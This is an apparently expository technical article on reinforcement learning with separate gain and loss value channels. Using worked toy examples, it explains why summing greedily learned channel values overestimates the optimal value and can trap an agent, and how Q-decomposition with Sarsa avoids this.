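# Why separately learned gain and loss values cannot simply be summed for control

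## Reinforcement learning with separate gain and loss channels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave from reward, a number it receives after each action that is high when things went well and low when they went badly. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most agents keep one running estimate of future reward, but some keep separate estimates for gains and losses. In these agents, a gain channel learns only about rewards of zero or more, a loss channel learns only about rewards of zero or less, and an arbitrator uses both sets of estimates to pick the action. Because total reward is gain plus loss, adding the two estimates is exact for any fixed way of behaving. But it can fail badly when each channel estimates what it would get if it alone chose every later action.

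### States, returns and values

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$, which describes its situation, and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The model specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that still matters, which is a hard requirement to meet when a channel receives only part of the state.

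The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A delivery robot at a depot can drive to a customer's porch, which drains the battery and gives a reward of −1, then hand over the parcel on the next step, which gives +5 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the depot is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. With a discount factor of 0.1, it is −1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, so the robot would do better to stay at the depot and get 0. Discounting also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of +1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

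A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Action values matter more here because an agent can use them to compare actions without knowing where each one leads.

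### Policy evaluation and control

Policy evaluation means estimating the value of some given policy, good or bad. Control means finding the policy with the highest value. Both rest on the fact that the return from now equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step. For a fixed policy this gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

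For the best policy, whose action values carry a star, it becomes:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible rewards and next states. The two lines differ only in that the first averages the next action values, weighting each by how often the policy takes that action, while the second takes the largest of them.

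For example, suppose the robot has a second option on the porch, so that it can either deliver for +5 or turn back for 0, and either ends the task. Under a policy that chooses between them with equal probability, the porch has a state value of 2.5, and driving there from the depot has an action value of −1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.25. Under the best policy, these values are 5 and 3.5. Both pairs of values are correct for their own policies, but many problems with split rewards come from using one kind of value in place of the other. The weighted average of a sum equals the sum of the weighted averages, but the maximum of a sum need not equal the sum of the maxima.

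### Sarsa and Q-learning

An agent rarely knows the probabilities in these equations, so it has to learn values from experience. After each step, it moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target that combines the reward it just received with its current estimate for the next state. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It requires an assumption about which action comes next, and two standard algorithms make different assumptions.

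Sarsa bootstraps on the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The name spells out the five things the update needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins developed in 1989, bootstraps on the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

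The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward its target. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the robot's estimate for driving starts at 0, and its values for the porch are already correct. The robot drives, loses 1, and then happens to turn back. The Sarsa target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so the estimate for driving falls to −0.5. The Q-learning target is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the estimate rises to 1.75.

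Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour the agent is following, including its random exploration. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the best behaviour even while the agent follows a different one. Tabular Q-learning converges to $Q^{*}$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. Sarsa does too if the agent also gradually reduces its random exploration to zero.

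In a common teaching example of this difference, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and picks its action at random one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the cliff edge, which would be best if the agent never acted at random. Because it does, it sometimes falls. Sarsa takes the random actions into account, learns a longer route away from the edge, and collects more reward during learning. Similarly, the arbitrator in a divided agent always chooses the next action, so a channel's value is too high if it is calculated as though the channel's own best action will come next.

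### Dividing the reward between two channels

Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, a study of navigating robots, divide the reward $R$ by its sign:

$$r^{+}=\max(R,0),\qquad r^{-}=\min(R,0)$$

The two parts always sum to $R$. Each channel has its own table or network of action values, $Q^{+}$ for gains and $Q^{-}$ for losses, and updates it from its own part of the reward. Both learn from the same sequence of actions. When the delivery robot drives to the porch, the gain channel receives 0 and the loss channel receives −1. Under the coin-tossing policy, driving has a gain value of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 and a loss value of −1, which sum to the 1.25 calculated before.

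Rewards can be divided between channels by source as well as by sign. If one action brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 12 at the same moment, the net reward is −2, and a split by sign leaves the gain channel with nothing. A designer who knows where the rewards come from can instead send 10 to one channel and −12 to the other. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward function has infinitely many decompositions, and they recommend one in which each part depends mainly on a few features of the state. The choice matters for control because it determines which rewards each channel learns from, and so where the channels can rank actions differently.

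The arbitrator needs more from the channels than their favourite actions. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut through traffic, take the main road, or stay where it is, and the channels supply these values:

| Action | Gain value | Loss value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 6 | −7 | −1 |
| Main road | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut ranks first in the gain channel, and staying home ranks first in the loss channel. An arbitrator that adds the values picks the main road, which ranks first in neither and would never be considered if each channel only recommended one action. Other arbitrators choose differently from the same values. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent with one set of action values for reward and another for norm violations. The agent first keeps only the actions that do best on violations, then compares their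 reward values. Applied to loss instead of violations, this rule would keep the robot at home.

The most practical reason to divide the reward is that the parts can be much easier to learn. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses a maze game called Pac-Boy, in which the player earns +1 for each fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. The maze has 76 positions, 75 places where a fruit may lie, and two ghosts, which makes about $10^{28}$ states. A channel for a single fruit depends only on the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, which makes 152 combinations. Dividing the reward only into gains and losses would help much less evenly. The loss channel would depend on the positions of the player and the two ghosts, about 440,000 combinations, but the gain channel would still have to track all 75 fruits, with about $10^{24}$ combinations.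 Dividing the reward makes learning easier when the parts depend on few variables, and separating gains from losses does not guarantee that.

Separate values are also easier to inspect. The robot's table shows that the main road beats the shortcut because it gives up 2 in gains to avoid 6 in losses. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use trade-offs of this kind to explain an agent's choices. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the separate values to find faults, such as missing information in the state or a penalty that discourages exploration. They also measure how much an agent's decision would change if one part of the reward were removed. A part can have a large value and almost no influence if the agent receives about the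 same amount of it whatever it does. The drawback of separate values is that the agent must learn many predictions instead of one. MacGlashan and colleagues' first, naive version did markedly worse than the undivided algorithm on a set of standard control tasks, and matched it only after two corrections to the training method.

Some researchers are also motivated by the hypothesis that brains learn about reward and punishment partly separately. *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning* offers some support for this hypothesis from recordings in epileptic patients.

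### Three design choices

Two agents can split the same reward into the same channels and still behave quite differently. The framework of Laroche and colleagues, who call the channels advisors, can classify nearly all of these systems by three choices.

One is the policy that each channel evaluates, or in other words the next action on which it bootstraps. A greedy channel assumes the action that is best for itself, as in Q-learning; Laroche and colleagues call this "egocentric". A joint-policy channel assumes the action that the arbitrator would take ("empathic"), and a random-policy channel averages over all next actions equally ("agnostic"). Let $Q_k$ be the action values of channel $k$, $r_k$ its part of the reward, and $a_{\text{arb}}$ the arbitrator's choice in the next state. The three targets are then:

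$$\text{greedy:}\quad r_k+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$$

$$\text{joint-policy:}\quad r_k+\gamma\,Q_k(s',a_{\text{arb}})$$

$$\text{random-policy:}\quad r_k+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In the delivery robot's gain channel, a greedy target values the porch at 5 and a random-policy target values it at 2.5. A joint-policy target values it at 5 if the arbitrator would deliver there and at 0 if it would turn back. Running Sarsa inside a channel gives a joint-policy target because the next action taken is the arbitrator's choice, apart from some exploration. MaxPain, an earlier method that Wang and Uchibe build on, uses none of these three targets in its loss channel. That channel bootstraps on the worst next action rather than the best, so it learns how much pain is possible from each state, and the agent then steers away from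 that pain.

A second choice is how much of the state each channel receives. State abstraction gives a channel only the part that its own reward depends on, and the small numbers in Pac-Boy come from it. But it causes a problem for joint-policy channels, because the arbitrator's next action depends on the values of every channel, and so on everything that any of them receives. A fruit channel that doesn't receive the ghosts' positions cannot predict that the arbitrator is about to move away from a ghost. Laroche and colleagues have such a channel estimate the arbitrator's action from its own partial state, but their guarantee that learning converges no longer holds in that case.

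The arbitrator most often combines the values with a plain sum, as van Seijen and colleagues do, but it can also weight the channels, take a vote among them, or give one strict priority. Wang and Uchibe turn each channel's values into a policy, one that seeks gains and one that avoids losses. The robot acts on a weighted mixture of the two policies' action probabilities, so the arbitrator never adds a gain value to a loss value.

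## Why values add for a fixed policy but not under maximisation

Two channels can both learn correct values and still produce a sum that leads the agent to the worst behaviour available. A task with two states is enough to show this. The agent starts in a hall, where it can exit for a reward of +1, which ends the task, or enter a room for a reward of 0. In the room it has three actions:

| Action | Gain | Loss | What follows |
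|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | 10 | −12 | The task ends |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | The task ends |
| Wait | 0 | −1 | The agent stays in the room |

The discount factor is 0.9. Grabbing might represent taking a prize that carries a heavy fine. The designer divides the reward by source rather than by sign.

An undivided agent solves this task correctly. In the room, grabbing has a net value of −2 and waiting only adds losses, so the best action is to leave, which has a value of 0. Entering the room from the hall is therefore worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the agent should instead exit, which is worth 1.

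### Additivity for a fixed policy

Suppose both channels evaluate the same policy $\pi$, good or bad. With the channel now in the subscript, because the superscript names the policy, the total value is:

$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,(r^{+}_{t}+r^{-}_{t})\Big]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r^{+}_{t}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r^{-}_{t}\Big]\\&=Q^{\pi}_{+}(s,a)+Q^{\pi}_{-}(s,a)\end{aligned}$$

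The second line uses linearity of expectation: the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when the two quantities depend on each other, so it doesn't matter that the prize and the fine always arrive together. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the same result for any number of weighted reward parts.

For example, suppose an agent in the room picks each of the three actions with equal probability. Its gain value $G$ satisfies $G=(10+0+0.9G)/3$, which gives 4.76. Its loss value $L$ satisfies $L=(-12+0-1+0.9L)/3$, which gives −6.19. These add up to −1.43, the same value an undivided learner gets by solving $V=(-2+0-1+0.9V)/3$.

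Gain and loss values add only if they share a discount factor as well as a policy. Suppose the gain channel discounts by 0.9 and the loss channel by 0.5, and the policy is to wait once and then grab. The gain value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the loss value is −1 + 0.5 × (−12) = −7, so the sum is +2. But the policy's true value is negative under either discount factor (−2.8 with 0.9 and −2 with 0.5).

### The inequality for control

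In control, each channel looks for the policy that is best for its own part of the reward. Let $V^{*}_{+}(s)$ be the highest gain value that any policy can reach from state $s$, and $V^{*}_{-}(s)$ the highest loss value, meaning the one closest to zero. No policy can beat either figure, so for every policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}_{+}(s)+V^{\pi}_{-}(s)\le V^{*}_{+}(s)+V^{*}_{-}(s)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the inequality also holds for the policy with the highest total value:

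$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{\pi}\big[V^{\pi}_{+}(s)+V^{\pi}_{-}(s)\big]\le\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{+}(s)+\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{-}(s)$$

When the agent maximises the sum of gains and losses, a single policy has to produce both. When it maximises them separately, the two maxima may come from different policies, and it can follow only one. The same argument applies to action values, with the first action held fixed.

The signs of the rewards play no part in this proof. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, establish the inequality for any set of rewards combined with positive weights. They take a different route, which also shows where the error enters. They start with values equal to the immediate rewards, apply the Bellman update over and over, and show that every round preserves the inequality, because

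$$\max_{a'}\big[Q_{+}(s',a')+Q_{-}(s',a')\big]\le\max_{a'}Q_{+}(s',a')+\max_{a'}Q_{-}(s',a')$$

In the room, the first round gives waiting a gain value of 0 and a loss value of −1, which correctly sum to −1. In the second round, the channels bootstrap for the first time, each maximising separately over the next action. The gain value of waiting rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the prize will still be there on the next step. The loss value stays at −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, because the agent could leave on the next step. The sum is now 8, while an undivided learner's value for waiting is still −1. Separate maximisation produces the whole error of 9 in this round, and later rounds change nothing.

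### The room with greedy channels

Once learning has finished, the arbitrator receives these values in the room:

| Action | Greedy gain value | Greedy loss value | Sum | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | 10 | −12 | −2 | −2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 9 | −1 | 8 | −1 |

Every number in the two greedy columns is correct for its own channel. The 8 is wrong because it adds the value of taking the prize on the next step to the value of leaving without paying the fine, and the agent can't do both.

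The arbitrator picks waiting. On the next step the agent is still in the room with the same values, so it waits again, and it never stops. Its return is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, the worst available. Waiting $n$ times and then grabbing would return $-10+8\times0.9^{n}$, and waiting $n$ times and then leaving would return $-10+10\times0.9^{n}$. Waiting for ever brings no more gain than leaving at once and 10 more in losses, so it isn't a compromise between gains and losses either.

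The error also affects the agent's choice in the hall. Entering has a greedy gain value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and a greedy loss value of 0, so it looks worth 9, compared with 1 for exiting. The agent enters and gets 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Entering would still look better than exiting even if the agent had to walk 21 steps down a corridor to reach the room, since $10\times0.9^{21}$ is about 1.09.

More experience doesn't correct the mistake. Each time the agent waits, the gain channel's target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the loss channel's target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Both targets equal the current estimates, so neither estimate changes. The error appears only when the combined value is checked. After a wait, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which is 1.8 less than the summed estimate of 8.

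That figure of 1.8 has a general meaning. Let $Q_{\Sigma}$ be the sum of the two greedy action values, and measure the disagreement in a state by

$$d(s)=\max_{a}Q^{*}_{+}(s,a)+\max_{a}Q^{*}_{-}(s,a)-\max_{a}Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)$$

In the room this is 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. Adding the two channels' Bellman equations and substituting $d$ gives:

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\,d(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\Sigma}(s',a')\Big]$$

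This is the Bellman optimality equation for a slightly different task, which adds a bonus of $\gamma d(s')$ whenever the agent moves to a state where the channels disagree. An agent that acts on summed greedy values is optimal for that task. In the room, the bonus is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per step, so waiting seems to give a reward of −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 each time, for a discounted total of 8 if the agent waits forever. Laroche and colleagues call a state like this, where staying put looks better than pursuing any goal, an "attractor".

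Adamczyk and colleagues derive a correction term that uses the same bonus. They show that the sum exceeds the true value by no more than an agent could earn if the bonuses were its only reward. In the room this limit is 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18, so the true value of waiting lies between 8 − 18 = −10 and 8. The actual value of −1 falls within this range, but the range is too wide to show whether waiting is better than leaving.

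The sum of the gain and loss values is exact when both channels evaluate the same policy, so the error comes from the greedy targets. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) keeps the plain sum and changes only the learning rule. The agent reaches the best overall policy when each channel uses Sarsa, but not when each uses Q-learning.

### When the two sides are equal

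The best total value equals the sum of the channels' best values exactly when a single policy is best for both channels from that point on.

Suppose that one policy $\pi$ achieves both $V^{*}_{+}(s)$ and $V^{*}_{-}(s)$. Its total value is then their sum, which no policy can exceed, so $V^{*}(s)$ equals the sum. Conversely, suppose that $V^{*}(s)$ equals the sum, and take any policy with the best total value. Its gain value is at most $V^{*}_{+}(s)$ and its loss value is at most $V^{*}_{-}(s)$. If either were lower, the total would be below $V^{*}(s)$, so the policy must be best for both channels.

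For an action value, the condition applies from the next step onwards. Grabbing and leaving satisfy it trivially because both end the task, so their sums of −2 and 0 are correct. Waiting does not satisfy it, because afterwards the best gain policy grabs and the best loss policy leaves.

*Data-driven Dynamic Multi-objective Optimal Control* (2020) calls a policy that is best for every objective at once a "utopia solution", and notes that it cannot normally be achieved because the objectives conflict over time. The timing matters in the hall, where entering brings neither gain nor loss itself, but its summed value is wrong by 9 because of a conflict one step later.

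When there is no utopia solution, researchers usually look for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) adopts this goal for that reason. A policy with the highest total value is always Pareto optimal, because any policy that did better on one part of the reward and no worse on the other would have a higher total. A policy that chooses actions by summing greedy values may not be Pareto optimal. In the room example, it waits forever, with a gain of 0 and a loss of −10, although leaving would give 0 for both.

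### Convexity in the reward

The optimal value is a convex function of the reward, and the inequality for control is one case of this convexity. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points.

For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the value, and adding two reward functions adds their values. The optimal value is the largest of these linear functions:

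$$V^{*}_{R}(s)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{R}(s)$$

The maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) cites the standard theorem that a task with a single reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many such policies, so the graph consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, where the best policy changes. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves convexity in the weights on several rewards by following the Bellman update round by round.

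In the room, let gains have weight $1-\lambda$ and losses weight $\lambda$. Grabbing is then worth $10(1-\lambda)-12\lambda=10-22\lambda$ and leaving is worth 0. Waiting for ever is worth $-10\lambda$, which is never better than leaving. The value of the room is therefore the larger of $10-22\lambda$ and 0:

| Weight on losses | Value of the room | Height of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
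| 0.25 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the gain channel's problem and the last row is the loss channel's. Every reward in the middle row is half its real size, so doubling the row recovers the original task, whose true value is 0, while the two channels' values sum to 10. Applying convexity at the midpoint and then doubling proves the inequality for any task.

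The same gap appears if a coin toss decides whether only gains or only losses count. An agent that sees the result before acting can grab when gains count and leave when losses count, for an average of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. An agent that must choose before the toss averages −1 from grabbing and 0 from leaving, so its best average is 0. Separate greedy channels calculate what the first agent would get, but in the actual task gains and losses both count, and the agent must make a single choice for both.

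Convexity also bears on a warning by MacGlashan and colleagues that the values a channel learns for one policy do not predict what the agent will get once it adapts its policy to new weights. The values still hold for the old policy, and they give a minimum for the adapted one because the agent could always keep the old policy. In the room, an agent that has learned to leave predicts 0 whatever the weights. If the designer cuts the weight on losses to 0.25 and raises the weight on gains to 0.75, the agent can get 4.5 by switching to grabbing.

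### Bounds on the total value

Greedy values still contain information about the best total, even where their sum is wrong. Singh and Cohn (1997), in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent with several tasks to do at once, such as a workshop with many jobs and a limited number of machines. Each task $i$ has its own best value $V^{*}_{i}$, and the payoffs add up. They proved that

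$$\max_{i}V^{*}_{i}(s)\le V^{*}(s)\le\sum_{i}V^{*}_{i}(s)$$

For control, the sum of the separate values is an upper bound on the total value. Singh and Cohn reason that an agent free to choose a separate action for each task would reach the full sum, and that constraints between the actions can only lower the total. A job shop is partly constrained, because two jobs cannot use the same machine at once. An agent with a gain channel and a loss channel is as constrained as possible, because both channels must evaluate the same action.

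For the lower bound, Singh and Cohn let the task with the highest value choose its best action every time and give the other tasks whatever actions remain. The agent then gets at least that task's value, provided the other tasks' payoffs are never negative. They assume throughout that all payoffs are zero or more. In their test task, the agent receives a payoff for each step on which it avoids a predator and no penalty for being caught.

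The lower bound fails when there are losses. The best single value in the room is the gain channel's 10, but the true value is 0. The gain channel's best policy collects the 10 but also incurs the fine of 12.

Recoding the losses as non-negative payoffs can change the task. Adding 12 to every loss in the room makes grabbing worth 10, leaving worth 12, and each step of waiting worth 11. Waiting forever is then worth 11/(1 − 0.9) = 110, so it becomes the best behaviour. This happens because the recoding adds a reward to every step, and waiting is the only action that lets the agent take more steps.

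A lower bound does survive if the agent follows the loss channel's best policy instead. That policy achieves $V^{*}_{-}(s)$ in losses, and whatever gains it picks up along the way are zero or more. The total is therefore at least $V^{*}_{-}(s)$:

$$V^{*}_{-}(s)\le V^{*}(s)\le V^{*}_{+}(s)+V^{*}_{-}(s)$$

The same bounds hold for each action:

| Action | Best loss value | True best value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
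| Exit the hall | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter the room | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Grab | −12 | −2 | −2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | 8 |

These bounds rule out grabbing, which is worth at most −2 while leaving is worth at least 0, but they cannot rule out waiting. The gap between an action's upper and lower bounds always equals its greedy gain value, so the bounds are loosest for the actions with the highest greedy gain values. Singh and Cohn's merging algorithm starts from bounds of this kind and narrows them until it can discard every inferior action.

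The lower bound also relies on estimates having the same signs as the rewards they predict, which learned estimates do not always have. In a simulated moon landing, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the predicted value of crashing drifted above zero, although a crash can only bring a penalty. They stopped the drift by capping the learning targets at zero and penalising positive predictions.

MaxPain's loss channel, which bootstraps on the worst next action, gives a different lower bound. The sum of its value and the greedy gain value never overestimates the total, because the best gain policy cannot lose more than the worst case. In the room, waiting now has a loss value of −1 + 0.9 × (−12) = −11.8, and the sums are −2 for grabbing, 0 for leaving and −2.8 for waiting. The agent leaves, which is the correct choice. But suppose the prize carried no fine and the room also contained a pit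 with a loss of −50, which the agent could easily avoid. The sum for entering would then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −36, and the agent would miss a safe gain worth 9.

The upper bound can be useful during learning even when it is a poor basis for choosing actions. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) trains one network on the full problem and another on its separate subproblems, then penalises the full-problem network whenever its values exceed a bound calculated from the subproblem network. The agent acts on the full-problem network's values and uses the subproblem solutions only to calculate the bound.

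### When summing greedy values is exact or harmless

If the task ends after the next action, there is no later value to bootstrap from. Each channel's value is then its expected immediate reward, and these add exactly. The values also add exactly if the discount factor is 0 or if the agent has no choices left after the first action. In a version of the room without waiting, the sums would be −2 and 0, and the agent would leave. The sum for entering the hall would remain wrong, at 9, because entering leads to a further choice.

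**Independent actions.** Suppose a shop sets its prices and chooses its locks, and that prices affect only sales and locks affect only losses from theft. The best prices and the best locks together form the best overall plan, and its value is exactly the sum of their separate values. Singh and Cohn call the solution to such problems obvious. *FARO* (2026), a paper on dividing a risk budget between blocks of decisions, proves more generally that if each block has its own free choice and its own term in the objective, the best joint choices are exactly the combinations of the best separate choices. This no longer holds when the choices share a limit. If the shop has to pay for locks and price cuts from one budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other. Independence is also uncommon when the split is between gains and losses, because a single action often causes both.

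Summing the two channels' optimal values gives the correct value exactly when some policy is best for both channels. This condition is easier to meet when a channel has several best policies. If the prize in the room carried no fine, grabbing and leaving would be equally good for the loss channel. Grabbing would then be best for both channels, and the sums of 10, 0 and 8 would all be correct. If the agent will suffer the same total loss whatever it does, every policy is best for the loss channel, so summing is also correct.

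A split by sign would also remove the conflict in the room. Grabbing would count only as a loss of 2, so leaving would be best for both channels. The sums would be −2, 0 and −1, and the agent would correctly exit from the hall. The original problem would return if the fine arrived one step after the prize, because a split by sign would then send the prize to one channel and the fine to the other. Delaying the fine has this effect even if its discounted value stays the same, as it does when a fine of 12 now becomes a fine of 13.33 on the next step.

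A sum can be wrong and still rank the right action first. If it overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. If the errors differ, their size matters. With a prize of 1 instead of 10, waiting has a sum of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and a true value of −1. This error of 0.9 is smaller than leaving's true lead of 1 over waiting, so the agent leaves. It also exits from the hall, because entering looks worth only 0.9. Lowering the discount factor has a similar effect. With the original prize, waiting has a sum of $10\gamma-1$, so the agent chooses correctly when $\gamma$ is below 0.1, but it then gives almost no weight to anything more than a step away.

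*FARO* also gives a general limit on the loss from choosing by an approximate objective. If the approximation is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true objective, the chosen option is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because the approximation can undervalue the best option by up to $\varepsilon$ and overvalue the chosen one by up to $\varepsilon$. Summed greedy values never undervalue an action, so their limit is $\varepsilon$ per decision. The loss can recur at every step, so the limit for a whole task is $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\varepsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.9.

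The size of the errors depends on the task. Adamczyk and colleagues placed random rewards in empty grids of 36 and 100 squares, combined pairs of these tasks by averaging their rewards, and compared the average of each pair's values with the true values of the combined task. The agents also received a small penalty for departing from random movement. The approximation was good when few squares held rewards and became poor at a certain higher density. All the rewards were positive, so two sets of gains can also conflict if collecting one means giving up or delaying the other.

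## Q-decomposition: channels that learn the value of the arbitrator's policy

A greedy channel learns the wrong values because its target is computed as if the channel will choose the next action, when the arbitrator will. In 2003, Russell and Zimdars replaced that assumption and kept the rest of the design, including the plain sum. In their method, Q-decomposition, each channel learns how much of its own reward the agent will receive if the arbitrator keeps choosing the actions. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits them with the term "illusion of control" for the greedy channels' mistake.

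### One step of the algorithm

Each channel, or "subagent", has its own reward function and runs its own learning process. Kropotov (2020) describes the loop in *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom*, a thesis that builds a video game player this way. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns the next state and a separate reward for each channel. Every channel then sends the arbitrator its values for all the actions in the next state. The arbitrator adds these up for each action and picks the action with the largest sum, or occasionally a random one in order to explore. Each channel then updates its estimate for the previous state and action, using its own reward and its own value for the action the arbitrator just picked.

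The arbitrator itself learns nothing. The gain channel can learn the value of the arbitrator's policy without receiving the loss channel's values, because it receives the arbitrator's choice, which already reflects the losses.

Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard published the same method in the same year under the name modular Sarsa(0), or GM-Sarsa. They tested it on a fruit-collecting task. Russell and Zimdars used two tasks that require an agent to coordinate several behaviours, which Laroche and colleagues describe as racing and scheduling. Laroche and colleagues credit Russell and Zimdars with studying more thoroughly when the method finds the best policy, and criticise Sprague and Ballard for not addressing a difficulty that arises when each channel receives only part of the state.

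### Why channels send values instead of recommendations

Russell and Zimdars argue that their design has advantages over designs in which subagents recommend actions. One is that the arbitrator can pick an action that ranks first in neither channel, like the delivery robot's main road. The room from the previous section could offer a fourth such action, reach, which might mean taking a smaller prize that carries a small fee. It brings a gain of 6 and a loss of −1 and ends the task. Its total of 5 is the best the agent can do. But the gain channel would recommend grabbing and the loss channel would recommend leaving, so an arbitrator that has to follow one of them would get −2 for grabbing or 0 for leaving.

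With Q-decomposition, the arbitrator receives these values once learning has finished:

| Action | Gain value | Loss value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| Reach | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 5.4 | −1.9 | 3.5 |

The arbitrator picks reaching. Waiting has a value of 3.5 because the agent would reach on the next step, which gives a gain value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and a loss value of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9.

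An arbitrator could also choose reaching from complete rankings, since it ranks second in both channels. But rankings omit the sizes of the gains and losses. If reaching brought a gain of 0.6 and a loss of −0.9, it would still rank second in both channels, even though the agent should then leave.

Sending values helps only if they are the right values. Greedy channels would send 9 and −1 for waiting, which sum to 8. Since 8 is more than the 5 for reaching, the agent would wait forever and forgo the 5 it could have had.

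Kropotov also considers an arbitrator that learns which module to let choose the next action. This design places few restrictions on the rewards, which don't even have to add up to a total. In the room, however, the agent could never reach, because neither module would choose to. Kropotov rejects the design for a different reason. To pick the right module in every state, the arbitrator may need all the information that the designer was trying to divide up.

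### How local Sarsa updates add up to a global one

Russell and Zimdars have each channel learn with Sarsa. Let $a'$ be the arbitrator's next action. The two updates are:

$$Q_{+}(s,a)\leftarrow Q_{+}(s,a)+\alpha\big[r^{+}+\gamma Q_{+}(s',a')-Q_{+}(s,a)\big]$$

$$Q_{-}(s,a)\leftarrow Q_{-}(s,a)+\alpha\big[r^{-}+\gamma Q_{-}(s',a')-Q_{-}(s,a)\big]$$

Adding them, and writing $Q_{\Sigma}$ for the sum of the two values, gives:

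$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)\leftarrow Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma Q_{\Sigma}(s',a')-Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)\big]$$

This is the ordinary Sarsa update for the total reward. The arbitrator also chooses its actions from $Q_{\Sigma}$ alone, so a divided agent and an undivided one will take the same actions at every step if they start from the same totals, break ties in the same way and draw the same random numbers. The split by itself therefore doesn't change the performance of a tabular agent with access to the full state. Any advantage must come from something else, such as smaller channels or values that are easier to interpret.

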